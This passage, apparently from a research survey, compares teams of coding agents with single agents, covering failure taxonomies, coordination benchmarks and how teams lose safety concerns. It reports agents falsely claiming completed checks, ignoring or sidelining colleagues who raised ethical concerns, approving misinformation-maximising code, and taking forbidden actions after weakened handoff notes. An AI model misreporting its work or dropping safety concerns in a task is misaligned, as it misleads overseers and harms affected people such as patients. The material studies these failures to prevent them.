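Lyu and colleagues argue that teams become less useful as models improve. A single agent can acquire every advantage they identified by checking its work for longer, starting again with an empty context, or dividing its code into modules. Newer models already do some of this unprompted. In the long runs, the single agent's median program grew from 1 file with GPT-5.6 Sol to 21 with GPT-6.1 Sol. On the 16 hard tasks, the average gain from using a team fell from 8.8 points with the older model to 2.8 with the newer one. Xue and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since AECP added little to the strongest single agent they tested.

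But the fall from 8.8 to 2.8 is partly due to one task, quinn. GPT-6.1 Sol's team scored 28.4 points less than the single agent on it, largely because one worker's module made every network call wait 30 seconds. Without quinn, the average gain fell from 8.1 points to 4.9. On the ten hard tasks in the random sample, the median gain even rose with each new model.

The figures for individual tasks help explain how both trends can appear in the same study.

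| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | Gain from a team | GPT-6.1 Sol alone | Gain from a team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| atlas | 47.4% | +29.5 | 88.2% | +2.3 |
| gittype | 51.6% | +23.2 | 88.5% | +3.2 |
| skeema | 68.7% | +17.0 | 92.8% | +2.3 |
| typst | 49.1% | +1.4 | 61.1% | +9.5 |
| solar | 50.9% | −3.2 | 63.5% | +9.2 |
| stgit | 63.7% | +0.5 | 77.6% | +8.5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, the better model, nearly finished atlas, gittype and skeema alone, and the team's advantage on those tasks almost disappeared. On typst, solar and stgit, its teams gained 8 to 10 points, while the older teams had gained almost nothing. Each model had only one team run on these last three tasks, so some of the change may be chance, but the results suggest that better models change which tasks benefit from a team.

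Samway and colleagues expect people to give agents larger tasks as models improve, from bug fixes to scientific discovery and open-ended research. If they are right, some tasks will always be left unfinished by the best single agent, and teams may keep their advantage on those. This is a forecast, and neither study tested a task on that scale. A team also gains little when a task is too hard for it. On FFmpeg, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 12.7% alone, and a team added only 2 points.

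The case for teams is strongest when there is a deadline. A better single agent may eventually check its work as thoroughly as a team and write equally modular code, but it still has to work in sequence. On solar, GPT-6.1 Sol alone ended with a better compiler than the team for the same money, but the team was ahead after four hours.

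## How teams of coding agents fail

Some of a team's failures, such as the orchestrator's faulty edits on solar, could happen to a single agent too. Others occur only because different agents wrote different parts of the program.

In a coordination failure, every module passes its own tests and follows what the contract specifies, but the modules don't work together. In a coding error, a single module is wrong by itself. With a bad plan, the modules work together but form a program that the user didn't ask for.

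### Three bugs in the invoicing program

Suppose a worker has to write a function that adds up the items on an invoice, and writes this:

```python
def subtotal(items):
    return sum(item.price for item in items)
```

The function ignores quantities, so it calculates the total for two chairs at €50 each as €50. This is a coding error that a test of the function alone would reveal.

Two other workers write a function that finds a customer's invoices and a command that prints their totals:

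```python
# Storage module
def find_invoices(customer):
    return {inv.number: inv for inv in invoices if inv.customer == customer}

# Command line
for invoice in find_invoices(customer):
    print(invoice.total)
```

In one example of a coordination failure, the contract states only that `find_invoices` returns the customer's invoices. The storage worker returns a dictionary with the invoice numbers as keys. The command-line worker expects a list, and tested its loop with a stub that returned one. Looping over a dictionary in Python gives its keys, so the combined program crashes when it tries to read a total from an invoice number.

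Finally, the user wants discounts, with tax charged on the discounted price. The orchestrator's plan tells a worker to add the tax first and subtract the discount afterwards:

```python
def amount_due(invoice):
    tax = round(invoice.subtotal * invoice.rate)
    return invoice.subtotal + tax - invoice.discount
```

For a €100 invoice with a €10 discount and 20% tax, the customer pays €110 instead of €108. The worker followed the plan, and the function fits the other modules. Only comparing the plan with the user's request would reveal that the plan is wrong.

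The cause of a failure can lie somewhere other than where the failure appears. The dictionary caused a crash because the orchestrator left the return type out of the contract, so one could also blame the plan. The definition is based on which test would reveal the failure and does not determine who was at fault.

Mediratta and colleagues sorted failures similarly, by testing each half of the work separately. When one agent handled both requests and failed, the cause was an error in its own code 92% of the time. When two agents had to change the same code in parallel and failed, both halves passed their own tests 58% of the time. Nearly all of those failures produced a Git conflict, so they were easy to notice.

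### The MAST taxonomy

The best-known catalogue of team failures is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025). Six experts developed its categories by reading 150 traces (full records of what the agents wrote and did) from five systems, including ChatDev and MetaGPT. They started without a list of failures and revised the categories until further traces added nothing new. OpenAI's o1 model then applied the categories to 1,642 traces from seven systems, covering programming, mathematics and general tasks.

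MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design accounts for 44% of the labels, misalignment between agents for 32% and verification for 24%. These modes matter most for code:

| Failure mode | Share of labels | How it might look in the invoicing team |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating steps | 15.7% | A worker searches the same files again |
| Acting against its own reasoning | 13.2% | An agent decides that the tax module is wrong, then edits the renderer |
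| Not recognising completion | 12.4% | Agents keep revising code that is already finished |
| Disobeying the specification | 11.8% | The program can't print an invoice by its number |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The tester approves a tax of €0.20 |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The tester checks only that the program starts |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% | A worker guesses whether amounts are in cents |
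| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The orchestrator merges code that a reviewer rejected |
| Withholding information | 0.85% | A worker changes a return type and tells nobody |

Two of the paper's examples come from ChatDev. When the prompt for a word game said not to use a fixed list of words, the agents used one anyway. They also wrote a chess program that passed superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled, but was never checked against the rules of chess.

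A single agent could have made both mistakes, and many MAST failures aren't coordination failures in the sense used here. Even in the group for misalignment between agents, the most common mode is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can happen without a team. Without that mode, the group's share of failures falls from 32% to 19%.

MAST also fits some teams better than others. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST's traces came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. According to the paper, failure modes such as losing the conversation history or repeating steps don't arise when each agent has its own context. Workers with separate contexts can still repeat each other's searches, a problem that AECP's shared findings address.

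#### How well the annotators agreed

Three experts labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the definitions. They did this three times with different traces. Cemri and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of decisions on which the annotators agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The experts reached 0.88 in the final rounds.

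The o1 model agreed with the experts on 94% of decisions, but its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.77. Most failure modes are absent from most traces, so annotators who usually answer "no" will often agree by chance. The two figures imply a chance agreement of about 74%. The model missed 23% of the failures the experts marked, and 17% of the failures it reported were ones the experts hadn't marked.

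#### Frequencies and causes

People can agree that a failure mode occurred in a run even if it didn't make the run fail. Cemri and colleagues found many of the same modes in successful runs. In ChatDev, incorrect verification occurred in 25% of the failed runs and 20% of the successful ones. In MetaGPT, agents disobeyed the specification in 17% of the failed runs and 33% of the successful ones. These percentages seem to come from only about 30 runs of each system.

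The same failure mode can matter much more in another system. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents carrying out investigations. Incorrect verification occurred in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones.

The percentages for the 14 modes add up to 100, so they are shares of all labels, not of runs. They depend on which systems and models the researchers included. An earlier version of the study, which *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites, used about 200 traces and reported 37% instead of 32% for misalignment between agents.

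Other researchers have sometimes read too much into these figures. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write that teams fail 41% to 87% of the time "in production", mostly because of coordination problems. Those rates come from benchmarks, and Cemri and colleagues warn that the rates can't be compared directly because the systems weren't all tested on the same benchmark.

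Changing a system and running it again gives better evidence about causes. Cemri and colleagues did this with ChatDev on 32 programming tasks, using the same model throughout. The original version completed 8 tasks. A version with clearer roles, which stopped junior agents from ending a discussion too early, completed 11. Another version, which instead kept working until one agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review, completed 13. The design evidently matters, but the gains were small and most tasks still failed.

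### CooperBench

*CooperBench*, a benchmark from January 2026, isolates coordination by giving the same work to either one agent or two. Each of its 652 tasks pairs two new features for an open-source program. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, and the researchers wrote joint solutions to prove that they are compatible. But the separate reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of the tasks.

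Each of the two agents sees only its own feature and works in its own copy of the files, but it can message the other at any time. The harness then merges their changes, using a small model to resolve trivial conflicts. A pair succeeds only if the merged program passes the tests for both features.

| Model | One agent writes both features | Two agents write one each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
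| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 6% | 5% |

In the paper, pairs of agents using the two best models succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the single agent's rate. In a small test on 46 tasks, success fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four. Each extra agent presumably added another feature that had to pass, so success would have fallen somewhat even with perfect coordination.

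Messages took up to a fifth of the agents' steps. With GPT-5, messaging raised the share of tasks that succeeded after an ordinary merge from 14% to 20%. But once the harness had also tried to resolve the remaining conflicts, 28% of tasks succeeded with or without messaging. Messaging helped the agents avoid editing the same lines, but the harness could often resolve those conflicts anyway.

In one run, two agents had to add options to the same function in Jinja, a Python library for text templates. They exchanged ten messages with over 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One agent's option, `case_sensitive`, had to be off by default. The other agent included this option in its own version to avoid a conflict, but reported that it was on by default. The researchers argue that one clear message about the default would have prevented the failure. But the first agent had apparently already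 mentioned the correct value, so another message might also have been ignored.

#### Expectation, commitment and communication

The researchers read 50 failed runs by hand and assigned each to one of three causes.

- Expectation failures (42%): an agent knows its partner's plan but acts as if the partner weren't carrying it out. In one run, an agent said exactly where it would insert a variable, and the other wrote its code as if that variable wouldn't exist.
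- Commitment failures (32%): an agent doesn't do what it promised. One agent promised to add a check at lines 100–104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code didn't contain it.
- Communication failures (26%): the agents never exchange the information they need. One agent asked its partner which approach it preferred and got no answer.

With only 50 runs, each percentage has a margin of error of 12 to 14 points, so the ranking is uncertain. Xue and colleagues observe that in both expectation and commitment failures, the agents communicated but didn't act accordingly. These failures make up 74% of the cases, which supports AECP's approach of checking code against recorded contracts instead of encouraging more conversation.

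The CooperBench agents couldn't see each other's copies of the code, so they couldn't check before the merge whether another agent had kept its promises. Many real teams have an easier task because a worker can read the code another has already committed.

### What an orchestrator removes and what it moves

The CooperBench agents are peers, so the benchmark doesn't show how they would have done under an orchestrator. Mediratta and colleagues compared the two arrangements, using pairs of requests that involve either conflicting edits to the same code or a shared interface. Their orchestrator received both requests, gave each to a worker and wrote no code itself. The table shows how often the final program satisfied both requests, with the average for six combinations of harness and open-weight model on the right.

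| Arrangement | Opus 4.8, conflicting edits | Opus 4.8, shared interface | Open models, conflicting edits | Open models, shared interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two workers | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two peers, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |
| Two peers that can exchange messages | 20% | 63% | 24% | 66% |
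| Two peers with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |

The Opus 4.8 orchestrator removed most of the failures caused by conflicting edits. It did slightly worse than the single agent, by two tasks out of 50 for conflicting edits and three out of 35 for shared interfaces. The open-weight orchestrators were less effective and stayed 13 or 14 points below the single agent.

Much of the orchestrator's advantage probably comes from knowing both requests. When peers also knew both requests, they performed about as well as the workers under an orchestrator, or better, and conflicts fell from 67% of runs to 18%. In most conversations, the peers agreed on who would edit the disputed code, but in 15% of them, one agent did all the work.

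An orchestrator should prevent many communication failures because it can answer workers' questions about the design, but it doesn't stop workers from breaking their commitments. If a worker falsely reports that it has done a check, it misleads the orchestrator instead of a peer, and the orchestrator will rely on the report unless it reads or tests the code.

The orchestrator also has to integrate the agents' work. In May 2026, the CooperBench project published benchmark results for GPT-5.5 (CooperBench, 2026). A single agent completed 56% of the tasks, two peers that could share changes through Git completed 51%, and a team with a lead completed 61%. The lead wrote one feature and then merged in the other agent's work. The two changes conflicted in 79% of the team's tasks, and the lead resolved most of these conflicts.

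In 87% of the team's failures, the lead's merged change couldn't be applied or the program wouldn't load, so none of the tests ran. The report concludes that the features' logic was rarely at fault, although there are no test results from those failures to support this. The lead took a median of 2 minutes 12 seconds to finish after the other agent was done, about half of the total time.

A lead wasn't enough by itself. The team completed 31 of 50 sampled tasks, but 20 of 48 without its shared task list and 15 of 46 without its shared notes. Peers can also succeed with enough structure. In *Relic* (2026), two organised Claude Opus 4.6 agents with no fixed lead completed 28 of 47 tasks, compared with 13 for ordinary peers and 26 for a single agent.

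An orchestrator can avoid parallel edits by having workers take turns, but a later worker may then undo an earlier one's work. In Mediratta and colleagues' tests with conflicting requests, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's code in 23% of handovers. Showing agents the history of each other's edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers across both kinds of task. Judging from the transcripts, agents often seem to have mistaken another agent's edits for failed attempts at their own request. An orchestrator should therefore tell the next worker why the existing code is there.

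### Requirements lost in planning

Giving one agent the whole plan creates a further risk. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) observed it in a study of 50 Python projects, *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*. They compared a single agent with two teams whose members worked one after another. All the agents used the same tools and received only a list of requirements. A language model judged which requirements each program met, and it agreed with human experts on 76% to 84% of them.

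| Arrangement | Requirements met, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Requirements met, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 43.0% | 48.5% |
| Developer, then tester | 53.5% | 45.5% |
| Designer, then developer, then tester | 32.8% | 22.6% |

Adding a designer agent made the results much worse with both models. Zeng and colleagues think the developer agent relied more on the designer's plan than on the original requirements, which it could also read, and so copied the plan's mistakes into the program. They didn't test this directly, but Liu gave a similar explanation for the failures of weak managers.

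The researchers then examined 1,000 unmet requirements from the Gemini 2.5 Pro runs. They attributed 55.8% to planning, mostly because the agent had overlooked the requirement (27.9%) or misunderstood it (22.2%). Another 21.0% failed because they depended on a feature that didn't work. In the text, the researchers attributed only 5.6% to a lack of core ability, such as being unable to solve a technical problem, but the paper's table lists 3.2% for this and 5.6% for flawed architectural decisions.

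The sample includes single-agent runs, so the 55.8% figure for planning failures isn't the share of team failures caused by an orchestrator's plan. In single-agent runs, planning means only that the agent has to understand the task. The arrangement with the designer had the most unmet requirements, so it probably contributed about two-fifths of the sample and raised the share of planning failures. Limited model ability may also explain some of the failures, because a better model would probably overlook fewer requirements in a long list.

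### Detecting failures early

An orchestrator could limit the damage from a failure if it noticed the problem before the final merge. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) looks for early signs of failure in debates, where several agents answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own. It builds a taxonomy of communication failures from 3,211 debates that ended with a wrong answer and compares these with 500 that ended correctly.

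| Problem | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning errors | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination problems | 14% | 53% |
| Failure to correct an error | 37% | 94% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong view of the question | 8% | 60% |

Of the successful debates, 91% contained some error, so raising an alarm at every mistake would be useless. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but in the failed ones the agents then settled on a wrong answer or ignored a correction. Many of these problems began in the second round, when the agents first saw each other's answers.

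Pitre and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict whether such a problem would appear in the next round. The model used signals such as how much the agents disagreed, how often they changed their answers and how confident they said they were, but it received no text. The researchers report very high recall, meaning the model missed few problems, but a model with high recall can still raise many false alarms.

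Coding teams would need different signals, because their workers don't all answer the same question. Some candidates come from the studies of peers. In CooperBench, 29% of pairs had a merge conflict when an agent sent a plan in its first turn, compared with 52% of the other pairs. In Mediratta and colleagues' runs, agents left about a third of their messages unread, and read fewer than a quarter before their first edit. When the peers knew both requests, 61% of runs succeeded if they agreed on an owner for the disputed code, compared with 29% if they didn't. A harness could check for a plan, unread messages and a named owner while the agents work. These are correlations, though, so forcing agents to name an owner might raise the success rate by less than the difference between those runs.

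*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) argues that warnings come too late, because agents work within seconds. It proposes preventing overlap instead. Before work starts, a planner assigns separate parts of the code to agents that will run at the same time, and it schedules merges so that a changed contract is merged before the code that uses it. This should prevent many conflicting edits, but the planner has to know in advance which parts each task will touch, and workers often discover this only as they write.

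### Whether better models are enough

Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better models alone won't prevent these failures, since even organisations of very capable people can fail if they are badly organised. Their data allow a partial test of this, because they ran ChatDev and MetaGPT on 100 programming tasks each with CodeLlama, a small and weak model, and again with the stronger Qwen2.5-Coder.

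| Runs out of 100 with this failure | ChatDev, CodeLlama | ChatDev, Qwen | MetaGPT, CodeLlama | MetaGPT, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifting away from the task | 76 | 9 | 57 | 0 |
| Not recognising completion | 97 | 94 | 76 | 3 |
| Missing or incomplete verification | 67 | 16 | 55 | 51 |
| Total labels, all 14 modes | 801 | 293 | 580 | 213 |

The better model reduced the total by 63% in both systems, much more than the conjecture might suggest. It almost stopped the agents from drifting from the task. But in ChatDev the agents still failed to recognise when they had finished, and in MetaGPT they still didn't check their work properly. With the same model, each of these problems fell sharply or nearly disappeared in the other system, so they probably come from each system's design.

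Results from newer models are mixed. On CooperBench, peers scored 20 points below a single agent with GPT-5 and only 5 points below with GPT-5.5. But the newer peers could also share changes through Git and ran in a different harness, so the model may not explain the whole improvement. In the comparison from *Relic*, ordinary peers using Claude Opus 4.6 still completed only half as many tasks as a single agent. In *CoCoBench* (2026), where agents plan physical tasks together, average success fell from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, though the results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed fairly stable.

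Mediratta and colleagues' results support the conjecture less strongly than they first appear to. When the peers had no information about each other, Opus 4.8 did about as well as the open-weight models, at 16% and 19% on conflicting edits. But no model can match a function name it hasn't been given. When each Opus agent had both requests, the rate rose to 56%, close to the single agent's 62%. A better model may overlook fewer requirements and do more of what it said it would, but someone still has to give each worker the information it needs about the others' work.

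## Why a team can act less safely than one agent

A team can coordinate well and still write a program that harms people. AI companies train their models to avoid causing harm, and mostly test them as single agents. Relying on those tests for a team means assuming that agents that behave well alone will also behave well together. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls this the prevailing assumption in AI safety research and argues that it fails. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise warn that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

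### A concern that never reaches the orchestrator

Suppose the invoicing program has to email a reminder to every customer with an overdue invoice. The storage worker writes `find_overdue()`, which lists these customers. While reading the records, it notices a field called `no_email`, which marks people who have asked not to receive email. It reports: "`find_overdue()` returns all customers with unpaid invoices past the due date. All tests pass." The orchestrator gives the function to the reminders worker, and the program emails everyone on the list. A single agent would have had the field in its context when it wrote the email code, and would probably have skipped the customers who had opted out.

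The cause in this case is lost information, but the program could send the same emails even if the orchestrator told every worker about the field. If the roles are narrow, the worker on reminders may have instructions only to write the email's text, so it never considers who receives it. If responsibility is diffused, each worker could add the missing check but leaves it to the others.

Several studies have measured how much information gets lost. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), agents handle bank cases, and the orchestrator sees only the workers' written reports. *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites that paper's main result: the rate at which facts about the bank's policy were weakened or lost rose from 0% with a single agent to 85% with an orchestrator and workers. Chen and colleagues distinguish such unintended losses from tampering, such as a compromised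 worker sending malicious instructions.

Orchestrators also sometimes fail to pass on information that workers need. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator had the name of a data field but did not pass it to the coding worker in 29 of 292 builds. In one of these, the worker guessed three wrong names, so the finished program never read the contract it had to review. Even when a worker sends back a complete report, the orchestrator may not use it. In *Lost in Delegation* (2026), an orchestrator rejected a worker's correct publication date for a novel in favour of a different one from its own memory.

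A concern can also weaken as one agent passes it to the next. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with office tasks, such as sending a document to a vendor before a deadline when a required security approval is missing. A reviewing model recognised that the missing approval ruled out sending the document, a second model wrote a handoff note, and a third acted on the note without seeing the full policy. When the note stated the restriction in full, the acting agent never broke it. When the note left the approval for a later agent to sort out, it weakened or dropped the restriction 77% of the time, and the acting agent chose a forbidden action 61% of the time.

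The researchers then took 64 notes, nearly all of them damaged, and added that the action had to wait, what was missing, who could approve it, and what to do instead. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85% to 0%. When they left the notes damaged but told the acting agent to check for authorisation, the rate fell to 1.6%.

These rates don't show how often real teams lose a concern, because Sun and colleagues designed the notes to weaken the concern. They also had the acting agent trust the note and proceed despite mere caveats. But the repair experiment changed only the note, so it does show that lost information can cause a violation by itself.

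### Profit and ethics in twelve tasks

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with single agents running the same model. It uses ten consultancy tasks and two software tasks, each with a business goal that conflicts with an ethical one.

In the software team, the orchestrator received a requirements document, split the work and assigned it to workers through tickets. The workers wrote code in shared files, and each needed another worker's approval to finish a ticket. These approvals were the workers' only direct contact with each other. The researchers ran each arrangement 50 times on each task.

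One task was to write a program that recommends 50 news articles. The business score depended on views, and the ethics score depended on the share of misinformation. The researchers had given misinformation more views on average, so the list with the highest business score contained a lot of it. The other task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one, and the ethics score fell with every missed case.

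With Claude Opus 4.1, teams and single agents built different kinds of programs. On the news task, 30 of the 50 single agents combined a language model's judgement with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone. On the sepsis task, 24 single agents asked a model about each patient without giving it examples. Teams tried a wider range of methods, and 16 teams included examples. In runs with the newer Opus 4.5, programs without examples tended to treat every patient. Examples made the programs more selective, so they saved money but missed some cases.

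In one pair of news runs, the single agent's list contained 20% misinformation and got 2.7 million views, and the team's contained 88% and got 4.1 million. The team's documentation gave reducing misinformation as a goal, but a different worker had written the ranking code:

```python
article['priority_score'] = (
    article['misinformation_score'] * 0.7 +
    article['confidence'] * 0.3
)
```

The program put the articles with the highest scores first, so it recommended the ones most likely to be misinformation. The formula would make sense for a list of articles for a moderator to check, so this may have been a misunderstanding between workers rather than a choice of profit over ethics.

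The table shows how much higher or lower teams scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Tasks | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +55.0 | −48.3 | +6.2 | −4.5 |
| News | +8.7 | −14.2 | +9.8 | −14.2 |
| Sepsis | +16.3 | −15.4 | +1.3 | −0.7 |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap between a single agent and a team almost closed on the consultancy and sepsis tasks. On the news task, both became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap remained. Two OpenAI models showed no consistent gap, but GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics as a single agent, and GPT-5-mini's agents often failed to send each other properly formatted emails.

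#### How far to trust the scores

The software scores come from running the programs on data the agents hadn't seen, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the code. In the consultancy tasks, agents with roles such as cost analyst emailed each other and produced a business proposal. Seven language models graded each proposal for ethics, using a rubric based on the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow, so these scores warrant more caution than the software scores.

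In one task, a bank wanted to earn more from loans, and its data showed that poorer customers and some minority groups were especially profitable. The single agent refused to target them and proposed a different plan. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 1.0 for ethics and 0.1 for business, while the team scored 0.35 for ethics and 0.8 for business. Proposals lost business points if they switched to a more ethical problem, so the scoring method itself caused part of the trade-off between the two scores.

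Single agents also refused more often, and refusals received the top ethics score. When Shen and colleagues excluded refusals, the gap on the seven-point scale fell from 2.92 to 2.27 points. They also had people recruited online rate 74 proposals without knowing whether a team or a single agent had written them. These raters gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38, while the models gave the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study can't measure how much people would agree.

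Shen and colleagues looked for causes in the transcripts. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, usually didn't. Some agents ignored emails that raised concerns and then left the senders out of later discussions. In one news run, a worker proposed a strategy that maximised misinformation, and a second worker approved it even though it had written a more balanced algorithm itself. These episodes suggest that narrow roles and diffused responsibility both contributed, but the researchers didn't vary either one separately.

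### Diffusion of responsibility

People tend to do less about a problem when others could also act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The best-known evidence is an experiment by John Darley and Bibb Latané from the 1960s. According to tianpan.co's *The AI Bystander Effect* (2026), 85% of participants who thought only they could hear someone having a seizure tried to help, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too.

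Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether something similar happens in agent teams. Several of them had worked on the earlier study, and they reused its two software tasks with five Claude models. In their basic team, an orchestrator divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each of eight workers, who shared files but couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each model.

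In their version of the sepsis task, treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. If the program treats n patients, the budget requires

4,000n + 500(100 − n) ≤ 100,000

so n can be at most 14. Even a perfect program could therefore stay within the budget only by missing half of the cases. The agents knew both goals and had to decide which to sacrifice.

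With Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest model tested, the basic team's catch rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's result on one task therefore doesn't reliably predict how its teams will behave on another.

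The design of the team matters too. With Opus 4.1, Shen and colleagues had found a gap of 15 points on the sepsis task, three times the gap Srinivasan and colleagues found with the same model.

#### How the researchers measured it

To measure diffusion of responsibility, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read every agent's transcript. The model recorded whether any agent in a run tested the complete program on real data, whether any agent saw the program harming patients, and whether any agent then tried to fix it. It also recorded whether agents passed the problem to someone else or argued that it didn't need fixing. It had to support each positive answer with an exact quotation from the transcript. Sonnet 4.6 knew each program's final score, which could have influenced its answers.

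The basic team had nine agents that could notice a problem, but across the five models, an agent noticed harm in only 27% of the team's sepsis runs and 7% of its news runs. With Mythos Preview, the team tested the complete program and found harm less often than the single agent, and was less likely to fix the harm it found.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of the gap these behaviours explain. On average, the single agent caught 24.1 points more of the sepsis cases than the basic team. The difference fell to 18.4 points after they adjusted for whether an agent had tested the complete program, and to 16.8 after they also adjusted for whether an agent had seen harm. Once they included attempts to fix it, only 3.9 points remained. The behaviours therefore account for

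(24.1 − 3.9) / 24.1 ≈ 84%

of the gap. On the news task, the same adjustments reduced the gap only from 12.4 points to 10.4, or by 16%, and even that reduction could be due to chance.

The 84% probably overstates the effect of diffused responsibility. Almost two-thirds of the reduction came from adjusting for attempted fixes. An agent that tries to fix missed sepsis cases is trying to raise the score the regression explains, so attempted fixes and the score would be related whatever made the agent act. The researchers randomly assigned the arrangements but only observed the testing and fixing, and they warn that the percentage isn't a causal estimate.

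### Chats, reviews and safety leads

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several changes to the team. The table shows how much larger a share of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the basic team, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety document | Team with safety lead | Team with document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 54.2 | 53.5 | 78.9 | 84.2 |
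| Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 15.9 | 15.8 | 23.1 | 29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | −2.8 | 7.3 | 37.6 | 36.1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.3 | 15.9 | 19.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 10.5 | −0.6 | 10.9 |

The group chat let workers ask about interfaces and tell the whole team about problems. It closed most of the gap between a team and a single agent when the agents ran on Mythos Preview, but didn't help at all when they ran on Opus 4.6. A chat makes it easier to raise concerns, but it doesn't give any agent the job of looking for them.

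The researchers also required a reviewer to approve each module before its author could finish. The reviewer was a dedicated agent, a fellow worker or the orchestrator. In other runs, they told the reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these reviews reliably made the team as safe as a single agent. The study doesn't establish why, but it may be because reviewers in Shen and colleagues' transcripts tended to run the existing tests and approve the code. A reviewer who receives one module can also approve it correctly without learning how the complete program treats patients.

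The safety lead was one of the eight workers. The orchestrator made it responsible for the safety of the combined program and let it change any worker's files. In the same regression, more testing, discovery and fixing accounted for 76% of the lead's benefit on the sepsis task. On the news task, however, a lead alone improved the average safety score by only 1.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

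The safety document specified the system's safety requirements. The orchestrator wrote it before dividing the work and gave it to every worker. The document raised the sepsis score by 15.2 points on average, but testing, discovery and fixing accounted for only 6% of the increase. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made workers more cautious within their own modules.

The document and the lead together were the most reliable combination. On the sepsis task, they raised the average by 31.8 points, more than the 24.1 needed to match the single agent. On the news task, they recovered 8.5 of the 12.4 points. A higher sepsis score doesn't necessarily mean a better program, because a program can catch every case by treating everyone. With both measures, Mythos Preview's team scored about 25 points higher than the single agent on catching cases, so the team had probably become more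 cautious than the single agent.

### Telling the explanations apart

Sun and colleagues' repaired notes are the clearest test of whether lost information makes a team less safe, because the acting agent stopped breaking the rule once the note stated it fully. Lost information probably doesn't explain the whole sepsis gap. Every worker had the safety document, which stated what the system had to achieve, yet with Opus 4.6 the document closed only about a fifth of the gap. With Mythos Preview it closed 90%, although the team didn't test its program more often.

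Comparing the safety lead with another arrangement in Srinivasan and colleagues' study best separates the effects of narrow roles from those of diffused responsibility. In the other arrangement, the researchers told every worker that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety and should fix any safety problem it saw, even in another worker's module, so every worker had a broad role but they still shared the responsibility. If narrow roles were the only problem, this instruction should have worked about as well as a lead. On the sepsis task, it didn't close the gap, while a single named lead did with some models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

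The comparison isn't perfect, because the lead was assigned the safety of the whole program, while the other workers received it as a general instruction alongside their own modules. The lead may have succeeded because it had a clear task, not because it was the only one responsible. Giving several workers the lead's exact assignment at once could test this.

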